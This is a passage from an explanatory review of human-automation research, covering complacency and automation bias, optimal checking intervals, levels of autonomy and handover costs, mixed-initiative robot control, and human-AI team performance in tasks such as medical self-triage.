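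The two columns of the table give more direct evidence about familiarity, and they do not support the usual account. Among students who had seen no failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, but chance could easily produce this difference. With 22 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the extra exposure on that share runs from a fall of about 36 percentage points to a rise of about 11. The experiment found no sign that longer exposure does harm, but it cannot rule out moderate harm.

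The students who worked for two hours without a failure rated the aid as more trustworthy from block to block for the first three of the four blocks, but the share of necessary readings they opened stayed at about 92 percent, with no significant fall. In the group that met a failure at the start, trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students went on opening 97 percent of the necessary readings to the end. A tester who relied on the trust ratings would have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off, although the students' continued checking suggested that it had not.

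### Looking without seeing

A log of which readings a person opened does not show whether the person took them in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the experimenters stopped the simulation immediately after each student's decision and asked what the readings were, four of these five could not report them correctly. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The fifth student knew what the readings showed and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 4 failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

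An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 56 students, had suggested this explanation. Eighteen participants followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, 11 of them after opening all the necessary readings. Participants who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no more time than usual, as if they had not registered anything wrong. Manzey and colleagues compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at.

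Such an operator would look diligent in the supply vehicle's log and even in eye-tracking data. Asking the operator what the camera showed could reveal the lapse.

### When watching less is reasonable

In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) questioned whether researchers can infer complacency from missed failures. They argued that attention is limited, so a person with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will then miss some failures. A researcher can call an operator complacent only after working out how often an ideal operator would check and showing that the real one checks less.

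A simple model shows how to estimate that rate. Take a navigation fault in the supply vehicle that persists until the operator notices it. Such a fault begins once every *M* minutes on average. Each check takes *c* minutes away from the operator's other work, and every minute in which the fault goes unnoticed costs *k* minutes of recovery later. If the operator checks every *T* minutes, a fault lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before the next check. The cost per minute of operation is then:

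cost = c/T + kT/(2M)

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of late detection. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best interval between checks:

T* = √(2cM/k)

If a check takes ten seconds, each minute a fault goes unnoticed adds five minutes of recovery, and a fault occurs once in 50 hours, the best interval between checks is about 14 minutes. If engineers make the vehicle ten times as reliable, the best interval rises to 45 minutes, and an ideal operator's average delay in noticing a fault rises from 7 minutes to 22 without any complacency. The interval also grows when checking takes more away from other work, so an ideal operator with a second vehicle to steer would check the first one less often. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection fell when people had other tasks, and this could therefore partly be a sensible use of attention.

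Some of the behaviour in the capsule simulation also fits this view. In the first of the two experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while they kept opening more than 90 percent of the essential ones. The students had found a way to verify the diagnosis with fewer readings. A tester who only counted readings would have mistaken this for a decline in supervision.

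The objection has limits, because the best interval depends on how often the machine fails, and operators who go by their own experience don't know that. Twenty hours without a fault are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with one fault every 6.7 hours on average. At that rate the best interval is about 5 minutes. An operator who has stretched the interval to 45 minutes because of those twenty hours has gone far beyond the evidence, unless the engineers have test data that justify it.

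The low-reliability condition in the 1993 experiment is also hard to explain as an ideal allocation of attention. People whose automation was constantly poor had good reason to keep watching it, yet constant reliability as a whole led to worse detection than changing reliability. An ideal allocation also doesn't explain the students who opened the right readings but took nothing in, because they spent the time a check requires without getting the benefit.

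Testers can apply Moray and Inagaki's standard without settling the argument. They can estimate the fault rate from trials of the machine, measure how much each check slows the operator's other work, and ask safety engineers to estimate the harm from a late detection. The last figure will be the roughest, but the interval between checks depends on its square root, so if the engineers misjudge it by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two. Operators with six months' experience who check at a quarter of the recommended rate probably trust the machine too much, while those who check slightly less than newcomers did may only have learned the job.

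### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

The aids in these simulations did one narrow job, whereas a chatbot will answer almost any question in fluent prose, and its user may have no instruments to check it against. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School to find out how often people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers. They call adopting such answers uncritically "cognitive surrender", and they distinguish it from deliberately handing over a limited task, as one does with a calculator.

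Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Because the experimenters dictated which answers were wrong, GPT-4o's own ability matters little here, even though it is an old model by 2026 standards.

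People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 46 percent of the problems, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71 percent when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident in their answers than those without, 77 against 65 on a 100-point scale, and their confidence did not fall significantly with the number of wrong answers they had received.

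The 80 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot caused people to answer wrongly. It gave the wrong answer that people tend to choose on their own, and more than half of the unaided answers were also wrong. The figure therefore counts people who had already chosen that answer before the chatbot confirmed it. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm because it compares people who faced the same problems with and without faulty advice. Even that comparison includes problems on which people with access never opened the chat.

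In the second experiment, half of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. Time pressure lowered accuracy overall, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it changed how well people distinguished the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones.

These experiments measure something closer to a starting level of reliance, not trust that grows with use. Each participant answered seven problems in a single sitting, and those who had no feedback could not learn how often the chatbot was wrong. Participants may have brought their reliance from months of using other chatbots. Those who reported more trust in AI followed more of the wrong answers. Operators of a new AI agent may also start with too much trust, and a test that compares their first week with their sixth month would then understate the problem.

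### Remedies

Letting operators experience a failure in training has the best support among the remedies. In the capsule simulation, it cut the share of operators who followed a wrong diagnosis from 20 to 5 percent. It also avoids the problem Bainbridge raised with artificial failures on the job, because after training the machine can still be as reliable as its engineers can make it.

The result seems to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if operators need to experience a failure, not just hear that one is possible. Exposure also reduces the errors without eliminating them. In the experiment, the second failure was another wrong diagnosis and came at most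 two hours after the first. It therefore does not show that a driver who has seen the supply vehicle misread a ditch in training will notice a drifting position estimate a year later.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, feedback and money helped people judge the chatbot's answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed 92 percent of its correct answers, compared with 88 percent. Their sensitivity (d′), a signal detection measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2, so they had not just become more suspicious of the chatbot.

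But people given the incentives and feedback also did better than the control group when they worked without the chatbot. They solved 64 percent of problems unaided and 46 percent when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of 19 percentage points. The control group solved 42 and 31 percent, a gap of 12 points. The incentives and feedback therefore made people more accurate overall but did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Since everyone in the treated group received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Feedback would also be hard to reproduce at work, where an operator often learns that an answer was wrong only much later, if ever.

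Designers can also require operators to check before they approve. The two capsule experiments give a rough idea of how much this would help. Of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis when it counted, 16 had already opened all the readings they needed, so a rule that forced people to open them could have helped at most 13. A stricter rule would make operators enter the nitrogen flow, or say which side of the track the obstacle is on, before the approval button becomes active. That would be harder to do without paying attention, but each check would take more work.

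A fixed waiting time before an automated repair may prompt operators to check more carefully than a requirement to approve it. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which the most automated aid carried out its repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. People using this aid spent longer verifying its diagnoses than those using a less automated one, and coped better when the automation failed completely. When Manzey and colleagues let participants approve the repair as soon as they liked, those with the most automated aid approved fastest. The fixed waiting time may explain the difference, but time pressure and practice also differed between the conditions in the 2002 experiment, so its result is hard to interpret.

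Another proposal is to have the machine only provide information and leave the decision to the operator. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two aids for pilots whose aircraft had begun to ice up. One showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was accurate. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, especially if it had recommended an action. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, however, people were about as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis whether the aid only named the fault or offered to repair it.

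Displaying the machine's uncertainty helps only if the machine is uncertain when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently, so their participants had no such cue. Suppose the supply vehicle errs at 5 percent of obstacles, and an uncertainty warning appears for 60 percent of its wrong choices and 5 percent of its correct ones. Over 1,000 obstacles, the operator sees about 78 warnings, of which 30 are justified, and gets no warning for 20 other errors. An operator who checks only when warned catches at most 60 percent of the errors. That is better than the 30 percent caught by someone whose checking has declined over months of use, but worse than the 80 percent caught by a newcomer. Evaluators who tested only new operators could therefore reject a display that would help experienced ones, or approve it before the operators had learned to treat the absence of a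 warning as proof of safety.

### Students, short sessions and low stakes

Using students is probably the least serious weakness of these experiments. Engineering students are fairly similar to the people who go on to supervise industrial plants, and the 2010 review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. But professional operators may fail at different rates, and setting a limit on the use of a real machine requires knowing their rate.

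The low stakes in these experiments are harder to discount. Manzey and colleagues paid each student 70 euros for completing the study, and a wrong diagnosis could not harm anyone. Accepting a diagnosis without checking it may have been reasonable under those conditions. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that people reject more wrong advice when they have something to gain and can see their mistakes, but the operator of a dangerous machine may have gone years without seeing a mistake.

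The largest gap in these experiments is their short duration. Manzey and colleagues note that the effects they studied normally develop over months and years, but a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours. Their longest run without a failure was 20 correct diagnoses in two hours. A supply vehicle that meets 30 obstacles an hour and errs at one in 10,000 would run for about 330 hours, on average, before its first error. The experiments show that people handle a first failure worse than a second, and that some stop taking in what they look at, but not whether attention keeps falling over those 330 hours or settles at a level the team can tolerate.

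## Experiments on changing the level of autonomy

Most of the experiments on complacency gave the machine a fixed share of the work. Designers can also vary that share, for example by requiring the operator's approval before the supply vehicle drives round an obstacle, or by letting the operator hand over the steering on easy ground and take it back at the ford.

An experiment on changing the level of autonomy can measure two kinds of loss in performance. The first is how much worse the team performs at one level than it would at another. The second is what the team loses while control passes between operator and machine, and for some time afterwards. A team may perform well both when the operator steers and when the vehicle steers itself, yet let the vehicle leave the road during a ten-second handover.

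### Better routine work, worse recovery

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions at different levels of automation. They used an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge, until it failed and they had to decide alone. Poorer situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness fell mainly because people who use automation receive information passively instead of actively processing it.

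Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) later combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They compared degrees of automation, which rise as a machine takes over more of a task, from gathering information to carrying out the action. Every experiment measured performance while the automation worked, and also measured performance after an unexpected failure, situation awareness before the failure, or both.

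Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise the results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness declined and people coped worse when the automation failed. The paper calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Which level of autonomy is better depends on how often the machine fails. If a higher level saves *b* minutes per trip but adds *c* minutes of recovery to each failure, it is better only when the vehicle makes more than *c*/*b* trips between failures. With three minutes saved and an hour of extra recovery, the vehicle must average more than 20 trips per failure. If poor recovery wrecks the vehicle, at a loss equivalent to 3,000 minutes of work, it must average more than 1,000. Testers who timed only routine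 trips would choose the higher level regardless of the failure rate.

Full automation can also worsen human performance when nothing fails. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in a simulated weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to fire. Tracking was least accurate under manual control, but people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

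### The dispute over professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and the behaviour of its systems. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, the degree of automation did not significantly affect how well they coped. Crews did better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness when they had more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

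Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their lumberjack prediction, because the valve had failed rather than the procedure system. On the supply track, if a tyre bursts while the route planner is working correctly, a more capable planner gives the operator more time to deal with it. The lumberjack prediction applies when the planner itself fails, for example by sending the vehicle into deep water.

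They made four other objections. For the awareness measure, operators identified which plant readings were important, but a trained operator may know this without having noticed the current values. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and during failures. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems followed the lumberjack pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given them little weight. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference. If each comparison used eight crews, the average effect would have to exceed one standard deviation of the differences between crews to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

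Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve seems right about the lumberjack effect. But a plant's owner also wants to know whether automated procedures leave crews less able to handle plant faults, and the study found no sign that they do. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments lacked professional operators in complex settings, and they call the effect's relevance to such work an open question. Testers therefore cannot assume that professionals are immune to the effect, or that it is as large for them as for laboratory participants. To find out, they would have to make the automation itself fail while the people who will use it are at the controls.

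### Four levels and four drones

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four levels of autonomy in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Each of the 41 participants supervised four drones, and more than half had never operated one. The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets, and the team had to label each target as friendly, enemy or neutral.

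At the manual level, the participant chose every label. At the advice level, the drone suggested a label and the participant selected one from a menu. At the consent level, the drone preselected its label in the menu, and the participant confirmed or changed it. At the veto level, the drone labelled and filed the target, and the participant could review the decision afterwards. Each participant flew one five-minute mission at each level. In every mission, the drones missed two targets. At the advice, consent and veto levels, they also got two labels wrong.

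| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose an unsafe convoy route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto gave nearly the same accuracy and workload. However, participants left more of the drones' labelling errors uncorrected as the level of autonomy rose, and they found the fewest of the missed targets at the veto level. This fits the lumberjack pattern. It hardly affected the overall score, with only two wrong labels per mission, but could matter a great deal with a less reliable drone.

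Under both advice and consent, the drone proposed a label and the participant made the final decision. The difference on the screen was small, but filling in the menu beforehand raised accuracy by four percentage points and significantly reduced workload. Two designs that a policy document would both describe as "in the loop" can therefore perform quite differently.

Rebensky and colleagues favour consent because it reduced workload while keeping people involved. The results on convoy routes add little support. Even the largest difference, four unsafe choices at the manual level against none with advice, would arise by chance about one time in eight. The trust results exclude six people whom the researchers removed as outliers before the analysis, either for extreme trust ratings or for taking an extreme number of photographs by hand, which they treated as a sign of distrust. Removing outliers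 can make averages steadier, but a tester looking for excess trust would want to keep these people.

Because the autonomy level stayed fixed throughout each mission, the experiment measured how much a given level hindered people who had just learned the task, but it could not measure any added difficulty from switching levels during a mission.

### What a switch costs

Researchers have measured this effect most often in cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. Drivers were quicker in more urgent situations and when a sound or vibration alerted them instead of a visual signal alone. They were slower when they had been holding a device or looking at another task. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were also quicker, a pattern similar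 to the first-failure effect with decision aids.

The meta-analysis also found that average takeover times and their spread tend to rise together. For example, if a distraction raises the average from two seconds to four and the standard deviation from one second to two, a driver who is two standard deviations slower than average needs eight seconds instead of four. This driver's takeover time increases by twice as much as the average, which matters when testers use takeover times to set a limit.

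A takeover request alerts the operator that the level is changing, whereas in mode confusion the operator is wrong about which level is active. For example, the supply vehicle might start driving itself after losing its radio link. When the link returns, the operator, still believing the vehicle is under manual control, moves the joystick and nothing happens. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because nobody is steering if the vehicle has handed back control without the operator noticing. Testers can look for mode confusion by asking the operator at unpredictable moments who is in control, and by counting commands that have no effect at the current level.

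Switching levels takes time even when everyone understands the switch. If one level saves *g* seconds per minute compared with another, and each switch takes *s* seconds, switching to the faster level and back saves time overall only if the team stays there for more than 2*s*/*g* minutes. For example, if self-driving saves six seconds a minute on gravel and a switch takes ten seconds, the gravel must last more than three minutes and 20 seconds. On a two-minute stretch, the team would save 12 seconds by self-driving but spend 20 switching, a net loss of eight seconds.

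To measure separately how much performance is lost to the switch and to the level of autonomy, testers could compare teams on the same piece of track. One group of operators would drive remotely from the depot to the far side of the ford, while another would take over from the vehicle just before the water. If the groups were equally skilled and practised, any difference between them at the ford would be due to the switch. To measure the effect of the level, testers would compare remote driving with supervised self-driving on the gravel, well away from any change of control.

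### Who should start the switch

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) investigated whether software, as well as the operator, should be able to change a robot's level of autonomy. At one level, the operator drove the robot with a joypad. At the other, the operator clicked a point on a map and the robot drove itself there. They compared human initiative, in which only the operator could switch levels, with mixed initiative, in which software could also switch in either direction.

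The software started a switch when the robot made poor progress, whoever was driving. A planner calculated how fast the robot would move towards its goal if there were no unexpected obstacles. The software subtracted the robot's actual speed to get the latest shortfall, *e*, and updated a running value, *E*:

E(now) = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × E(before)

In the first version, the software changed the level once *E* passed 0.07 metres per second. The researchers chose this threshold and the weight of 0.06 because these values best reproduced when operators had switched in an earlier experiment. The largest possible shortfall was 0.1 metres per second, so if *E* starts at zero, a robot at a standstill takes 20 readings to trigger a switch. A brief pause does not trigger one.

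In a pilot test, this version still switched too often. The researchers replaced it with fuzzy logic, which sorts shortfalls into overlapping categories such as medium and large instead of using one sharp threshold. They also stopped the software from switching while the robot was reversing, since whoever was driving was probably backing out of trouble.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. Artificial sensor noise hampered automatic driving in one area. In another area, they had to judge whether pairs of pictures showed the same object from different angles. In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through a university building, looking for hazard signs and stuffed animals that represented disaster victims. Between rooms, they marked what they had found on a floor plan.

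| | Time (seconds) | Switches per run | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated robot, operator switches | 418.5 | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Simulated robot, software switches | 392.3 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Simulated robot, either switches | 374.2 | 13.6 | 33.2 |
| Real robot, remote control only | 366.3 | 0 | 38.9 |
| Real robot, operator switches | 327.9 | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Real robot, either switches | 349.5 | 15.1 | 29.9 |

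In simulation, mixed initiative was fastest. But the same 16 people had produced the operator-only results seven months earlier, so they had already practised when they used the switching software. The software also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for four of the people. That is little intervention to explain a 44-second gain. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that learning may explain part of the result.

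Knowing that the software was there may have helped too. One participant said that if they neglected the robot completely, "at least it will do something meaningful". Such confidence frees attention for other work, but it could become excessive if the operator comes to rely on the software to fix problems it cannot handle.

The experiment with the real robot gave a clearer result on operator-initiated switching because the researchers rotated the order of the three arrangements. Operators finished about 38 seconds sooner if they could choose when to switch than if they had only remote control, a statistically significant difference. Times under mixed initiative fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

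Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts between the operator and the software over control. An operator might move closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggle to squeeze past a box that was missing from the map. The software detected only that the robot was not approaching its goal, and switched to automatic driving. The operator then took back control to finish the manoeuvre. The software could not start another switch for a couple of seconds after each one, but this did not prevent these conflicts.

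The switch counts fit that explanation. Operators made 11.7 switches per run when the software could also switch, compared with 9.1 when only they could. The software made 3.4 per run, so operators added about three switches for every four it made, roughly as expected if they were undoing most of its decisions. Runs with more software switches also took longer. The conflicts may have slowed people down, or the software may have intervened more often for people who were already struggling.

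One remedy is to give the switching software more information about the operator. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) describes a successor that considers the operator's state and apparent intention and ranks situations by how critical they are. In a simulated disaster, the successor produced fewer conflicts over control and fewer collisions than the earlier software. But the earlier software had also done well in simulation, and its conflicts with operators appeared when they drove a real robot and had reasons to leave the planned path.

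### A minefield with simulated people

Testing every possible division of work with real operators would take too long, so *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) uses rules to simulate the operators. In the simulation, a drone scans the road ahead, a person or an AI classifies it as clear or not, and one of them chooses the route for a ground vehicle. The AI is faster than the person but less consistent, because its accuracy varies greatly with terrain. Singh and Szajnfarber measured travel time, path length, mines hit and classification errors.

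They compared human-only and AI-only runs with a range of mixed arrangements:

- In the human-AI team, each classifies the terrain that suits it.
- A human approver must accept the AI's classification or reassign the case.
- A human selector chooses among routes that the AI proposes.
- With AI on the loop, the AI overrides the person's classification if it disagrees and is at least ten percent more confident.
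- With the human along the loop, the AI passes uncertain classifications to the person, as well as choices between roads with similar travel times.
- With the AI along the loop, the person can delegate decisions to the AI.
- Under command by veto, the person may reject the AI's choice of road but need not act.
- Under executive command, the person tells the AI to drive cautiously or aggressively.

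The simulation represents the human approver's trust as the minimum confidence the AI must report for the approver to accept its classification. This threshold falls with each correct decision by the AI and rises by 20 percent after the vehicle encounters a mine. If each correct decision lowered the threshold by one percent, it would take 18 to cancel the effect of one mine.

Some mixtures did better than both the human-only and AI-only runs, and some did worse than both. A team can beat both its members by giving each the conditions they handle best, as in the example of wet and dry tracks, but it can do worse than both if it divides the work wrongly. Suppose half the roads cross sand and half cross scrub. The AI misclassifies 2 percent of the sandy roads and 20 percent of the scrub roads, or 11 percent overall, while the person misclassifies 8 percent of both. If the AI takes the scrub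 and the person takes the sand, the error rate is 14 percent.

A trust rule can produce the bad division without anyone choosing it. During a long run of correct decisions on sand, the approver's threshold falls, so the AI keeps control when the road enters scrub. After a mine, the threshold rises, and the person takes back sandy roads that the AI would have judged better. Singh and Szajnfarber found that enlarging the map, with the same density of mines and the same confidence levels, greatly changed the ranking of some arrangements. One reason might be that longer runs between mines give trust more time to change.

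The type of arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. However, researchers can make even a small effect significant by adding simulation runs, so the size of the differences matters more.

The simulated people also do only what their rules specify. The approver grows more trusting as the AI makes correct decisions. But in the arrangement with the AI along the loop, the person grows more suspicious with each consecutive "clear" classification, until someone finds a mine or marks a road as unclear. Real operators might grow more trusting or more suspicious when nothing happens for an hour, or they might stop paying attention. In Manzey and colleagues' capsule experiment, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but people kept checking carefully. A single threshold for both trust and checking cannot reproduce that result.

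Simulated people can help testers decide which arrangements to try first with real operators, especially if testers vary the trust rules and check whether the ranking of the arrangements changes. But simulations cannot reveal a misunderstanding or a lapse of attention that the programmer did not include, so testers cannot use them to establish an autonomy boundary.

### Are levels the right unit?

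Some researchers doubt that the level of autonomy is the right thing to vary. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether levels-of-automation frameworks predict enough about complex work to guide the design of highly automated systems. They were replying to Kaber, an engineer who had argued that levels are useful.

Johnson and colleagues object on different grounds. They see interdependence as the important question, meaning how each member's work depends on the others' and how the team manages that dependence. A level of autonomy specifies who does what, but not whether either side can follow, predict or redirect the other.

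In the experiment with Blocks World for Teams, the game in which a student and an error-free agent fetched coloured blocks, the agent chose which room to search at both of the top two levels of autonomy. At the second-highest level, the person told it whether to find a block or deliver one, while at the highest level the agent decided this too. Sixty-three percent of participants thought their team had performed best at the second-highest level, and only 17 percent chose the highest. The agent spent less time idle as its autonomy rose, yet teams did not finish measurably faster, perhaps because the agent was doing work that its partner was already doing.

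*RT4T* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) also describes a study in which 12 people played the game in all-human teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 percent of their communication was progress updates, block locations and similar exchanges that the task did not strictly require. When the team had to deliver blocks in a more complicated order, progress updates became the most common kind of message. The software agent's designers might have reduced the confusion at the highest level of autonomy, without changing that level, by having the agent announce which block it was fetching.

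But the same experiment supports using levels of autonomy. Johnson and colleagues used Sheridan and Verplank's scale to help rank their four versions of the agent, and the ranking predicted how demanding and how hard to follow participants would find each one. They kept the agent's reports equally sparse in all four versions, so the effects came from the change in autonomy. The 18 experiments in the meta-analysis also show that levels have some predictive value, at least in the laboratory. Levels are useful in practice too. An operator can remember three named levels, software can prevent the vehicle from using one of them in fog, and an approval document has to specify what is approved.

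The two positions are compatible if testers treat a level as only part of the description of a team. Rebensky and colleagues found different results at two levels that differed mainly in whether the computer had filled in a menu. A test report on the supply vehicle's supervised mode should also state what the vehicle shows the operator, when it requests help and how the operator can redirect it. If the manufacturer later removes the display of the planned path, the mode's name and level will stay the same, but the earlier results may no longer apply.

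## Trials comparing people alone, AI alone and both together

A three-arm trial directly tests whether separate scores for people and AI predict how well they do together. Some participants do the task unaided, the AI does it alone, and other participants do it with the AI's help.

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows how wrong such a prediction can be. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, sometimes after seeing an AI's answer. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time in both tasks. With the reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the combination 69. With the birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the combination 90. Although the interface was the same, the combination was therefore four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone on the reviews and 17 points more accurate on the birds.

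### The average over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that includes Cabrera's results. It covers 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and both together. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

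The comparison may slightly exaggerate that loss because researchers pick the better partner after seeing the scores, and when the two are close, the winner tends to be the one that had some luck. This is unlikely to explain the much larger differences between types of experiment. The combination beat both partners in experiments where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

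The type of task mattered too. Combinations fell short when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and came out slightly ahead when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain for creative work is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

In more than 95 percent of the arrangements, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. That would explain why the combination did well with the birds and poorly with the reviews.

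Most of the AI in those experiments predated chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI, used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9 percent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

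The size of the new estimate is uncertain. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI agent checked a separate sample and disagreed with 17 percent of the inclusion decisions made after reading the papers. The direction of the result is more certain because it matches the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on different papers.

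### Symptoms lost in conversation

When members of the public ask a chatbot for medical advice, the result depends on the symptoms they describe and the medical information the chatbot gives them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

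Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, people often left symptoms out of their first message, so the models had less information than the full scenario contained. Even so, the models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers. The models' replies also varied with small differences in people's wording. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

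The 94.9 percent score is therefore an odd baseline. It shows what a perfect exchange between patient and chatbot could achieve, but no worried patient gives a chatbot a complete, well-written case, so no hospital or app could obtain that score just by removing the person. This problem matters less for the supply vehicle, which gets its information from its own sensors.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, eliminated the first of these losses. In March 2024, they recruited 600 adults in Germany, gave each a case written by a real patient and asked how urgently the patient needed care. The researchers had already entered the cases into ChatGPT and into Ada, an app that assesses symptoms. Participants then saw the advice from one of these tools and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada but barely changed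 with ChatGPT, going from 54.8 to 54.2 percent.

So people can use good advice, at least when someone else has entered the symptoms correctly. Ada had been right on 19 of the 27 cases in an earlier test, and people who saw its advice came fairly close to that. ChatGPT's advice may have been less useful. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that, in studies that tested them separately, language models' average accuracy on such decisions was between 58 and 70 percent and laypeople's between 47 and 62 percent. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 other people, some of whom criticised generic answers or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information.

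### Doctors who know what to ask

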